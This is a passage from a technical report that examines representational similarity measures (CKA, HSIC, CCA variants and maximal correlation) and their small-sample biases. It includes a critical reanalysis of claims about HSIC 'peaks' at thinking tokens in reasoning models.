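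A larger test compared 50 pairs of untrained networks with 50 pairs of trained ones, using the CIFAR-10 test images. Each trained pair had one network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and one trained on CIFAR-10. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, ordinary CKA scored none of the trained pairs above the range of the untrained ones, while adjusted CKA scored all of them above it. Neither version separated the two groups in later blocks.

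The correction assumes that input similarity adds linearly to a layer's Gram matrix, which is less plausible in deep layers. It also removes input structure that both networks preserve because it is useful. Since it uses the plug-in formula, small samples still inflate the corrected score, so some of the remaining 0.43 may be bias from having only 20 images. Cui and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for comparisons across different kinds of data, and expect it to change little when all the networks use the same data set.

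A permutation null doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling destroys both the agreement due to shared inputs and any agreement the networks have learned. Gröger and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since calibrated CKA stayed at zero in their simulation when unrelated random networks received the same random inputs. For random linear layers, that can happen only if the inputs vary in far more directions than the layers have units. Photographs and text have most of their variance in relatively few directions, so the result is unlikely to carry over to them.

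This problem affects comparisons of images with captions less, because the two models never receive the same input and similarity between pixels can't pass directly into a language model. But captions of similar photographs tend to use similar words, and even an untrained language model would place such captions near each other. Running the same images and captions through untrained copies of both models would show how much of the score comes from the data alone.

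## HSIC as a stand-in for mutual information in reasoning models

Researchers also use HSIC without the division that turns it into CKA. Mutual information is hard to estimate for layers with thousands of units, so some researchers compute HSIC and call the result mutual information. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. It reports that information about the correct answer jumps at a small number of steps, and that the words at those steps are often "Wait", "Hmm" or "So".

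They ran six models, five from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series and the model QwQ-32B, on 100 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. For every token a model generated, they recorded the state of the last layer. They also fed the correct answer to the same model and recorded its state. (In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Qian and colleagues define this answer as the worked solution together with the final result.) The HSIC between the two states gave one value per step and one curve per problem. They used the Gaussian kernel:

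$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two samples can be and still count as similar. Qian and colleagues chose σ by searching between 50 and 400 but don't state their criterion.

A step counts as a peak if its value lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile of its curve. The share of steps that were peaks ranged from 0.5 percent in Qwen-7B to 4.8 percent in Llama-8B. The reasoning models had higher averages and more pronounced peaks than the models they were trained from.

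This rule flags the upper tail of almost any distribution. It would flag about 0.35 percent of normally distributed values and 4.8 percent of exponentially distributed ones, so the measured rates don't show that peaks are a separate kind of step. The height of the peaks is only slightly better evidence. The average peak would be 2.2 interquartile ranges above the median for a normal distribution and 3.0 for an exponential one. The averages for the reasoning models ranged from 2.6 to 4.5, and only Llama-8B was far above 3. The words found at the peaks are stronger evidence for the claim.

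### From HSIC to mutual information

With a Gaussian kernel, population HSIC and mutual information (MI) are both zero exactly when the variables are independent. When the variables are dependent, one measure can rise while the other falls. Suppose X takes k equally likely values, Y is a copy of X, and the bandwidth is so narrow that different values have a similarity of 0. MI is then log k and HSIC is 1/k − 1/k², so as k increases from 2, MI rises and HSIC falls.

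| Equally likely values | MI (nats) | HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |

HSIC also depends on the units of measurement. If X has two values a distance of 1 apart, HSIC is 0.039 at σ = 1 and about 10⁻⁸ at σ = 50, although MI is 0.69 nats in both cases. A jump in HSIC along a curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that MI jumped.

Qian and colleagues connect their curves to accuracy through two bounds on a model's error rate, and these bounds concern MI. With y for the correct answer, H(y) for its entropy (the uncertainty about it), |𝒴| for the number of possible answers and h_t for the state at step t, the bounds are

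$$\frac{H(y)-I-H_b(p_e)}{\log(|\mathcal Y|-1)}\;\le\;p_e\;\le\;\tfrac12\big[H(y)-I\big],\qquad I=\sum_t I(y;h_t\mid h_{<t})$$

Here p_e is the error rate and H_b(p_e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. The lower bound is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With four equally likely answers, H(y) is 2 bits. If the states carry 1 bit of information about the answer, the error rate must lie between about 19 and 50 percent.

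Each term in the sum is the information that a state adds to all the earlier states, whereas the HSIC curves compare each state with the answer separately. If steps 10 and 20 carry the same bit about the answer, separate MI values would peak at both steps, but only step 10 would add anything to the sum. Summing the reported values gives an absurdly large total. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model averages 3.35 over about 510 steps, a total of roughly 1,700, while a choice among a billion equally likely answers has an entropy of only 21 nats.

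*IAPO* (2026), a training method for shorter reasoning, scores each token by its MI with the final answer, given the question and all earlier tokens. This quantity is closer to the one in the bounds. The final answer here comes from a sampled completion and can differ between completions of the same question, so MI is meaningful within a single question.

A single problem has one fixed correct answer, so mutual information (MI) with the correct answer can only be defined over a collection of problems, where each question determines its answer. If the model's first state after the question distinguished every question in the collection, it would already have the maximum MI with the answer before the model wrote anything. The upper bound on the error rate would then be zero, yet models get some problems wrong. The bound fails because its proof relies on the model always giving the most probable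 answer given its states, which the model may be unable to work out.

### Coordinates as samples

HSIC needs a sample of pairs, and neither version of the paper defines what one pair is. Elsewhere in this report, each sample is an input, but here each curve covers a single problem, and each value on it compares one token's state with one answer's state. If that is the whole sample, n = 1 and the formula would divide by (n − 1)² = 0.

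In a follow-up paper, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) compare the first 512 coordinates of a token's last-layer state with the answer's state, averaged over the answer's tokens. They describe this as Qian and colleagues' implementation. The natural reading is that the 512 coordinates are the samples, so pair i consists of coordinate i in the token's state and coordinate i in the answer's state.

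The bandwidths fit poorly with the view that the samples are coordinates. Two unrelated states with 4,096 units of variance 1 are about 90 apart, so bandwidths of 50 to 400 would suit whole states, but two coordinates of one state typically differ by about 1. Yauw and colleagues also set the bandwidth for one of their models from distances between whole states. Coordinates are still the most plausible samples, but neither paper confirms this.

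If coordinates are the samples, the score has a simple meaning. When σ is much larger than the differences between coordinates, the Gaussian kernel is nearly 1 − (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2σ². Centring removes the parts that depend on only one of the two coordinates and leaves xᵢxⱼ/σ², with x measured from its mean. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}\approx\frac{\mathrm{cov}(h_t,h_y)^2}{\sigma^4}$$

where h_y is the answer's state and the covariance runs over the coordinates of the two vectors. This is a measure of how far two vectors point in the same direction, multiplied by their sizes, and the familiar cosine similarity would express most of it more directly. There is no population value for it to estimate, since a model's coordinates are a fixed set and not a sample from a larger one.

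A high score can also occur without any connection to the answer. In many transformers, a few coordinates have very large values for almost every token, and these alone would make unrelated texts look similar. A useful control, which neither paper reports, would be to replace the correct answer with the answer to a different problem. Peaks that stayed in place would reflect the wording of the reasoning or its position in the text, not progress towards the answer.

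### Averages above the maximum

The scale of the results raises another problem. Qian and colleagues give the usual plug-in formula, tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², and with a Gaussian kernel this can't reach most of the averages they report. CKA is at most 1, so the HSIC of two Gram matrices is at most the geometric mean of each one's HSIC with itself. Let m be the average entry of K, and let rᵢ be the average of row i. Then

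$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n^2}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2-\frac2n\sum_i r_i^2+m^2\;\le\;m-2m^2+m^2\;\le\;\frac14$$

The first inequality holds because every entry lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the entry, and because the average of the squared row means is at least m². HSIC therefore can't exceed 1 for any n, and it can't exceed 0.251 for 512 samples.

| Model family | Average before reasoning training | Average after |
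|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama, 70B | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Qwen, 14B | 1.31 | 3.35 |
| Qwen, 32B | 1.77 | 4.04 |

All six Qwen averages are impossible under the stated formula. Yauw and colleagues also report values that are too high, with average peaks of about 3 for Llama-8B.

One possible explanation is that the code computes a normalised version of HSIC. With K_c and L_c for the centred Gram matrices and ε for a small constant, this version is

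$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[K_c(K_c+\varepsilon nI)^{-1}\,L_c(L_c+\varepsilon nI)^{-1}\Big]$$

Normalised HSIC behaves like a sum of squared canonical correlations between functions of the two variables. Each squared correlation is below 1, but the sum can approach n − 1, where n is the sample size. A narrower bandwidth brings more functions into the sum and raises the score. This would explain why Yauw and colleagues' average peak on mathematics problems rose from 0.27 to 1.51 when the bandwidth σ was reduced from 200 to 10. The explanation is a guess, since neither paper mentions a normalisation.

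If it is right, larger activations would have the same effect as a narrower bandwidth. That could explain part of the gap between Qwen and Llama, and reasoning training could raise the average simply by making the activations larger. This problem affects the positions of peaks within one curve less than it affects comparisons between models, but the positions would still depend on the size of each token's state.

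### Bandwidth in high dimensions

The choice of bandwidth matters even when the samples are ordinary inputs. In the running example, with 500 inputs and 4,096 uncorrelated units of variance 1, the squared distance between two inputs averages 8,192 and varies by about 2 percent. Because the inputs are all nearly the same distance apart, a small bandwidth makes them all look unrelated, while a large one makes them all look alike.

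If the bandwidth σ is too small, both Gram matrices approach the identity, as they did at σ = 0.1 in the previous section. In that limit, the plug-in HSIC is tr(HH)/(n − 1)². The centring matrix H satisfies HH = H and has a trace of n − 1, so this equals 1/(n − 1) for any pair of layers, whether or not they are related. Each layer's HSIC with itself has the same value, so the biased CKA is exactly 1. If σ is too large, every similarity is close to 1 and HSIC falls towards zero. The table shows approximate values for two unrelated layers.

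| Bandwidth σ | Similarity of two different inputs | Plug-in HSIC | Biased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.0020 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.0013 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.000001 | 0.89 |

At large bandwidths, biased CKA approaches its linear-kernel value of 0.89. The unbiased estimator averages zero in every row, but it can't recover information lost in the kernel. At σ = 10, the similarity of two different inputs is about 10⁻¹⁸, so debiased CKA becomes a ratio of two near-zero numbers.

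A common remedy is to set σ to the median distance between samples, which is about 90 here. PyTorch documentation for an HSIC metric offers such a rule. The rule works better when a few directions hold most of the variance. For Gaussian inputs with participation ratio PR, the standard deviation of the squared distances is √(2/PR) times their mean. For the steep spectrum, with a PR of 48, that is about 20 percent, which is enough for kernel values to differ between near and far inputs.

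### Recalibrating the peaks

Yauw and colleagues call the failure at a badly scaled bandwidth "kernel collapse" and tried to avoid it by setting the bandwidth separately for each model. They used σ = 50 for two R1-Distill-Qwen models and the median distance for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each model answered 200 problems in each of four subjects. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one peak.

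| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-8B | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

The two Qwen models show opposite patterns. Qwen-7B has almost no peaks on logic and common sense. Yauw and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's smaller width, but the calculation uses 512 coordinates for every model. Bandwidth seems a better explanation, because changing it brought the peaks back. The next table shows the same percentage for Qwen-7B at five bandwidths.

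| Subject | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.0 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 94.0 |
| Code | 89.5 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Logic | 41.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 60.5 |
| Common sense | 46.5 | 9.5 | 4.0 | 22.0 | 88.0 |

The two tables give different figures for code at σ = 50 (79.5 and 94.0 percent), although Yauw and colleagues describe the second analysis as an exact reproduction of the first. The answers were bare numbers for mathematics, full programs for code, template sentences for logic and written explanations for common sense, so a difference between subjects could come from the answers' wording.

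Bandwidth also changes which words appear at the peaks. On logic and common sense, words such as "So" and "The" dominated at σ = 100 and above. On mathematics, which the original claim was about, the three most frequent peak tokens for Qwen-7B were punctuation, whitespace or digits at all five bandwidths. Qian and colleagues' lists for this model include "So", "Let" and "Since", so the result seems to depend on details of the method that neither paper specifies.

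The peaks are also unstable. Yauw and colleagues sampled three chains of reasoning for each mathematics problem and divided the number of peak tokens common to all three by the number found in any. The average was 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. Some of this instability is genuine, since the chains differ in their wording. But the most stable peak token was the one that opens the chain, and a peak there can't reflect written reasoning because it comes before any. Depending on the model, this token was "First", "Okay" or a line break. Llama-8B began all 200 of its mathematics answers with a line break.

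Further evidence on whether peaks track good reasoning comes from their overlap with "deep" tokens, for which the model's prediction settles only in its last layers. Between 63 and 94 percent of peak tokens were deep, compared with 46 to 76 percent of all tokens. Yauw and colleagues treat this overlap as decisive evidence that peaks and deep tokens are linked, but the lowest overlap, for Llama-8B on code, may be no higher than chance.

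They also report that problems solved by genuine reasoning have fewer and weaker peaks than problems solved by luck, but their figures appear to show the opposite. The effect size is also negative when they compare genuine problems with lucky problems that have no peaks. Genuine problems can't have fewer peaks than those, so a negative sign seems to mean that they have more. The comparison is also partly circular, because a problem counts as genuine only if it has stable peaks. A direct test found no significant relationship between stable peaks and correct answers in any of the three models.

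### Testing for dependence with few samples

HSIC is more reliable as a test of independence, which only requires deciding whether the score exceeds chance. If the variables are dependent, the estimate behaves like an average of n separate contributions, so its scatter shrinks as 1/√n. *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation* (Szabó and Kalinke, 2024) shows that no estimator can do better in general. If the variables are independent, the separate contributions vanish and only products between pairs of inputs remain. About n² products with random signs add up to a total of order n, and dividing by n² leaves a scatter of order 1/n.

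This faster rate makes weak dependence easier to detect. For two independent Gaussian layers, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about √2/n, so a score above roughly 2.3/n is significant at the 5 percent level if the layers have many effective dimensions. That threshold is 0.005 for 500 inputs and 0.12 for 20 inputs.

Extra dimensions make a shared signal harder to detect, though. Suppose two layers have d independent units each, and one unit in the first layer is an exact copy of one in the second, while all the others are unrelated. Each layer's linear HSIC with itself is about d and the HSIC between them is 1, so the CKA is 1/d. To detect the shared unit about half the time, 1/d must reach 2.3/n, which requires about 2.3 inputs per unit. With 500 inputs, the test can detect the shared unit at that rate in layers of up to about 215 units. Layers of 4,096 units would need about 9,500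 inputs. A Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set to the median distance hardly helps, because it is nearly linear over the narrow range of distances in such layers.

Statisticians have two main ways of recovering some of this power. The first is shrinkage, which pulls the noisy estimates of covariance towards zero by different amounts in different directions. To help, it must change the real score relative to the shuffled ones, because multiplying them all by the same constant would leave the p-value of a permutation test unchanged. The second is to learn the kernel. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* trains a neural network to choose the similarity function that gives the test the most power. In the example, the kernel could be trained to ignore every unit except the shared one, but only with enough data to find that unit.

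Researchers must choose the kernel on data not used in the test, or repeat the choice for every shuffle. Trying several bandwidths and keeping the highest score inflates the result, just as searching for the best pair of layers does. A p-value for the best score from a search over bandwidths between 50 and 400 would need one of these corrections.

### Judging the score by its uses

The best evidence that the peaks matter comes from a test that measures accuracy rather than HSIC. Qian and colleagues collected the words found at the peaks, which they call thinking tokens, and stopped the models from generating them by setting their probabilities to zero. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks dropped substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little or no effect. Even if the HSIC scores can't be validly interpreted as MI, they led the researchers to words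 that the models need.

This is good evidence that the words matter, but weak evidence about mutual information. Qian and colleagues' final list, used in a later experiment, includes "I", "To", "But" and "If", among the most common words in English. Most tokens in a model's vocabulary are rare, so blocking a random selection would seldom interfere with a sentence. A fairer comparison would block equally common words that don't appear at peaks, and they don't say whether they matched the tokens by frequency. Although accuracy declined overall, it sometimes rose as they blocked more words. A model that couldn't write "Wait" might also write "But wait" instead.

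Qian and colleagues also used the list to improve the models. In one experiment, they passed the state through the same layer twice whenever the model produced a thinking token. This raised Llama-8B's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, by a relative 20 percent, which would be only two or three more problems if the model had originally solved 10 to 15. In another experiment, they appended a thinking token to a finished answer so that the model would keep reasoning. For the same length of output, this improved accuracy on two easier benchmarks. On AIME24, accuracy was slightly lower at some lengths and higher at the longest. These gains are evidence that the words are useful, but Qian and colleagues didn't test a list of words that commonly begin a new line of thought, which might have done as well.

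HIDE (2025) uses HSIC more modestly, to detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). It applies an adapted version of the unbiased estimator to the states of a few tokens from the prompt and the response, and treats weak dependence between them as a sign of hallucination. The samples are tokens, so HSIC has its usual form. With 20 independent tokens, the standard deviation of debiased CKA under independence would be about 0.07, and tokens from one passage are far from independent, so a single score is a poor estimate of dependence. But HIDE is judged by how well its scores separate hallucinated responses from sound ones, which depends only on how the scores rank the responses. An error that was the same for every response would therefore do no harm, but one that changed with the number of tokens could still mislead, because longer responses might then receive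 different scores whether or not they were true.

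## Canonical and maximal correlation: searching for the best-matching directions

HSIC and CKA add up the covariances of every pair of units. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead searches for the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of the other's that are most correlated. With thousands of weights to adjust, CCA finds a strong correlation in almost any small sample. Maximal correlation widens the search to all functions of each layer, which makes the problem worse.

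### SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA dates from the 1930s, but Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, were the first to use it to compare the layers of deep networks. They represented each unit by the list of its responses to every input in a data set, and each layer by the space of all weighted sums of its units' lists. They first kept enough of each layer's largest principal components to explain 99 percent of the variance, because they considered most low-variance directions to be noise. They then computed the canonical correlations between the two layers' components and averaged them.

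They used SVCCA mainly on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the lower layers settled first. So they tried freezing the lower layers early, which reduced computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. They also found that 25 SVCCA directions preserved nearly all the accuracy of a layer with 512 units.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to the plain average. Many canonical correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had levelled off, so they treated those directions as noise that should count for less. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, weights each canonical correlation ρᵢ by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for:

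$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j|\langle h_i,z_j\rangle|$$

Here hᵢ is the list of values of the i-th weighted sum across the inputs, and zⱼ is the list of responses of unit j. By this measure, networks trained on correct labels were more alike than networks trained on randomised labels, and wide networks were more alike than narrow ones. A set of 200 networks trained with different learning rates fell into five clusters.

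### Layers that fill the space

Raghu and colleagues saw it as an advantage that CCA is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, since the next layer could undo such a transformation with its own weights. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance also makes CCA useless once the width p reaches the number of inputs n. In their proof, X and Y are two tables of activations with n rows, p columns and rank n. Adding p − n suitable rows to each table produces invertible square matrices, X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible too, and XA = Y. An invertible linear transformation therefore turns any such layer into any other, so a measure unaffected by these transformations can't distinguish the layers.

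Geometrically, canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two subspaces, one for each layer. Each unit has n responses, one per input, and subtracting their mean leaves a space of n − 1 dimensions. With three inputs, this space is a plane, and two units with different response patterns are enough to span it. If both layers have at least two such units, both subspaces are the whole plane, and every canonical correlation is 1. The same happens with 500 inputs and 4,096 units, since each layer fills all 499 dimensions.

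Canonical correlation can fail for narrower layers too. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, note that two subspaces must share a direction if their dimensions sum to more than the dimension of the space containing them. After centering, two layers of 300 units on 500 inputs share at least 300 + 300 − 499 = 101 dimensions, so at least 101 canonical correlations are exactly 1 whatever the layers contain.

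The weights in PWCCA don't help here, because any weighted average of ones is 1. SVCCA helps only if its first step discards enough components. Suppose both layers have the steep spectrum from the first section, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For Gaussian activations and 500 inputs, keeping 99 percent of the sample variance retains roughly 470 of the 499 available components. Two unrelated layers would then have about 440 canonical correlations equal to 1.

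### The score of unrelated layers

Below this limit, the null baseline follows from the squared cosines in the first section. Suppose two unrelated layers have p and q units, with p no larger than q. Choose p perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the first subspace and q that span the second. The squared canonical correlations add up to the sum of the squared cosines over all pq pairs of directions. Each squared cosine averages 1/(n − 1), and there are p canonical correlations, so

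$$\text{average squared canonical correlation}=\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{pq}{n-1}=\frac{q}{n-1}$$

With 50 components kept on each side and 500 inputs, this is 0.10.

The largest canonical correlation is much higher because it is the result of a search. A fixed direction in the first layer has a squared correlation of about q/n with its best match in the second, which gives a correlation of 0.32 in this example. Searching over the first layer as well raises the correlation to roughly √(p/n) + √(q/n), or 0.63. The exact limit is slightly lower. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, give it for independent Gaussian data, with c₁ = p/n and c₂ = q/n:

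$$\rho_{\max}^2\to\left(\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)}+\sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}\right)^2$$

The formula is easier to remember in terms of angles: if c₁ = sin²a and c₂ = sin²b, the largest correlation is sin(a + b). For 50 components on each side, a and b are both 18.4 degrees, so the largest correlation is sin(36.9°) = 0.60. It reaches 1 when the two widths add up to n, as follows from the argument about intersecting subspaces.

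| Components kept per layer (n = 500) | Average squared correlation | Average correlation (SVCCA) | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

All the figures are for unrelated layers. Choosing the components by variance doesn't change them, because each layer's components are chosen without using the other layer. The figures also vary little between samples. With 50 components per layer, the largest correlation is typically 0.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

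The baseline also depends on the choice of average. Klabunde and colleagues list both the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation as standard, and the table shows that the mean correlation has the higher baseline. This higher baseline affected the test that Morcos and colleagues used to justify their weights. They simulated two layers of 200 units on 2,000 data points. In one version, the layers shared 20 dimensions and the other 180 were independent noise. The plain mean would be 0.10 with unlimited data. At 2,000 points, the noise directions have an average correlation of about 0.26, which raises the mean to 0.33. Sampling error therefore masked part of the dilution that the weights were meant to correct.

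### What the baseline explains

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check for any similarity measure. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, each layer in one should be most similar to the layer at the same position in the other. They trained ten small image networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the corresponding layer scored as most similar under each measure.

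| Measure | Corresponding layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing among the nine layers tested would succeed 11 percent of the time. The null baseline probably explains part of the failure. If every image position counts as a separate unit, the first layer has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 units, while the last layer before the output has 64. On the 50,000 training images, a 64-unit layer would have a mean squared correlation of 0.33 with an unrelated first layer but only 0.001 with an unrelated layer of its own size. Some bias toward wide layers would remain even with unlimited data, because a wide layer has more units from which CCA can reconstruct a narrow one.

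The results for the Transformer networks in the same study support this explanation. All their layers have the same width, so all candidates have the same baseline, and Kornblith and colleagues recorded activations for 75,804 tokens. PWCCA found the right layer 87 to 96 percent of the time and linear CKA 74 to 96 percent, depending on where in the layer the activations came from.

Kornblith and colleagues also objected that CCA ignores the scale of each direction, which is a problem at any sample size. Networks trained from different initializations tend to share their largest principal components, and training depends on scale. But two networks that match only in their smallest components can get as high a CCA score as two that match only in their largest. This objection was one reason they proposed CKA as a replacement.

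The original claims of Morcos and colleagues are fairly safe from small-sample bias. They averaged each filter's response over the whole image, which left at most 512 units per layer in their standard network. If they used all 50,000 training images, the baseline of the mean squared correlation was about 0.01. The networks trained on correct and randomised labels had the same widths, so the baseline can't explain the difference between them. When comparing wide and narrow networks, they used a random 128 filters from each. This equalised the baselines, and they note that it should if anything have made the wide networks look less alike. Kornblith and colleagues also found, using CKA, that wider networks are more alike.

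Morcos and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and the distance between networks, and suggest that the distance could predict accuracy without a validation set. This suggestion is weaker because the networks differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and closer to each other. The correlation therefore doesn't show that distance predicts accuracy among networks of the same width.

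CCA can also mislead about whether lower layers settle first, even with unlimited data. Suppose a first layer applies 64 filters to patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Each patch contains 27 numbers, and 64 random filters are enough to span every weighted sum of them. Before the nonlinearity, the untrained layer and its trained version would have 27 canonical correlations, all equal to 1, so CCA would show the layer as finished before training began. The nonlinearity and the 99 percent cut-off weaken this effect, and the success of early freezing is separate evidence that lower layers need less training. But the CCA curves alone can't establish how early those layers settle.

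Some findings hold under both SVCCA and CKA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared networks on three tasks, and both measures grouped the networks by architecture.

### Which correlations and directions are recoverable

A real correlation has to stand out from the ones that the search finds by chance. Bao and colleagues studied layers in which a few pairs of directions are truly correlated and everything else is independent Gaussian noise. A pair with true correlation ρ shows up in the sample only if

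$$\rho^2>\sqrt{\frac{c_1c_2}{(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}}$$

With 50 components on each side and 500 inputs, the threshold is a correlation of 1/3. Below it, the largest sample correlation stays near 0.60, as if the layers were unrelated. Above it, the sample value separates from the rest but is still too high. For equal widths, with c = p/n, their formula reduces to

$$\rho_{\text{sample}}\approx(1-c)\,\rho+\frac{c}{\rho}$$

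A researcher can solve this equation for ρ and take the larger root. For example, a sample value of 0.65 gives ρ = 0.5. In the paper's simulation, with 500 variables in one set, 1,000 in the other and 5,000 samples, true squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 produced sample values of about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. A fourth true value, 0.16, was just below the threshold and could not be distinguished from noise.

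It is possible to recover the size of a correlation without recovering the directions that produce it. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that if the widths grow in proportion to the number of inputs, the estimated weighted sums never converge to the true ones. They measure the error as the angle between the estimated and true sums, each treated as a vector of values across the inputs.

| True correlation | Sample value | Angle between estimated and true |
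|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 0.60 | near 90° |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 53° |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 36° |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 20° |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 9° |

The table again assumes 50 components per layer and 500 inputs. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the angle in the first row below the threshold, but they have not proved it. When the true correlation is zero, there is no true direction to find. At a true correlation of 0.4, the sample value is only 0.01 above the null value, so the two would be hard to tell apart in practice.

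These errors affect anyone who interprets the directions, as well as PWCCA, whose weights depend on the estimated directions. They are a small concern for the 512-unit layer of Raghu and colleagues, because with 50,000 images the error for a true correlation of 0.9 would be about 3 degrees.

The results don't depend much on the noise being Gaussian. *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations* (Ma and Yang, 2022) proves the same threshold for other distributions, under roughly the condition that the fourth moment is finite. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated very heavy-tailed noise and measured angles of 26 and 30 degrees where their formula predicts 25 and 28.

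The assumption that only a few directions are correlated is more doubtful, because two trained layers that receive the same inputs may share hundreds of directions to some degree. The null baseline would still be correct, but the correction for a single correlation may not be.

### Allowing any function

Maximal correlation has no useful plug-in estimate for continuous data. Suppose the 500 observed values of X are all different. For any function ψ of Y that is not constant on the sample, we can define φ at each observed value of X to equal ψ at the paired value of Y. The two functions then agree on all 500 inputs, so their sample correlation is 1. The same construction gives a correlation of 1 at any sample size, even when X and Y are independent. It also applies when Y is a label with ten classes, since only one variable needs distinct values.

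This happens for the same reason as with wide layers in CCA, where a layer needs about as many units as there are inputs before its linear combinations can take any pattern of values across those inputs. In maximal correlation, functions of a single unit can already do this, so the estimate depends entirely on how the researcher restricts the functions.

The simplest restriction is to divide each variable into bins and allow only functions that are constant within a bin. As Huang and Xu (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets*, explain, the maximal correlation of two variables with finitely many values is the second singular value of the table

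$$B(y,x)=\frac{P(x,y)}{\sqrt{P(x)\,P(y)}}$$

The largest singular value is always 1 and belongs to constant functions, which carry no information. Suppose 100 inputs fall into two bins per variable, with 30 low on both, 30 high on both and 20 in each mixed cell. Every marginal probability is 0.5, so each joint probability is divided by 0.5, and the entries of the table are 0.6 and 0.4. The singular values are 1 and 0.2, and the second is the maximal correlation.

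With ten bins, a function has ten values, and subtracting its mean leaves nine free dimensions. The binned estimate is therefore the largest canonical correlation between two sets of nine variables, and the earlier formula gives a baseline of 0.27 for p = q = 9 and n = 500. The formula is a limit for large tables, and a typical value at this size is closer to 0.24. The next table gives the limit for independent variables and bins of equal size.

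| Bins per variable (n = 500) | Estimated maximal correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 250 | 1.00 |

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide a relationship. In the first section's example, y is the square of x, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Splitting x at zero and y at any point makes the binned variables independent, so the estimate tends to 0. Splitting x into four equal bins and y at 0.25 brings the estimate back to 1. Binning is also impractical for a whole layer, because two bins for each of 4,096 units would create 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells.

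### Learning the functions from data

The alternating conditional expectation (ACE) algorithm finds the best functions without building the whole table:

1. Start with any function g of Y that has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each value x, set f(x) to the average of g(Y) over the inputs with X = x, then rescale f to variance 1.
3. For each value y, set g(y) to the average of f(X) over the inputs with Y = y, then rescale g.
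4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the correlation between f and g stops rising.

In the two-bin example, let g be 1 for high values of Y and −1 for low ones. Among inputs with high X, 60 percent have high Y, so f, the average of g, is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. For low X it is −0.2. Averaging shrinks the function to a fifth of its size, and this factor is the maximal correlation. When the variables have more than two values, weaker relationships shrink faster than the strongest one, so after enough rounds of averaging only the strongest remains. Huang and Xu note that the algorithm is equivalent to the power method, a standard way of finding the largest singular value of a matrix.

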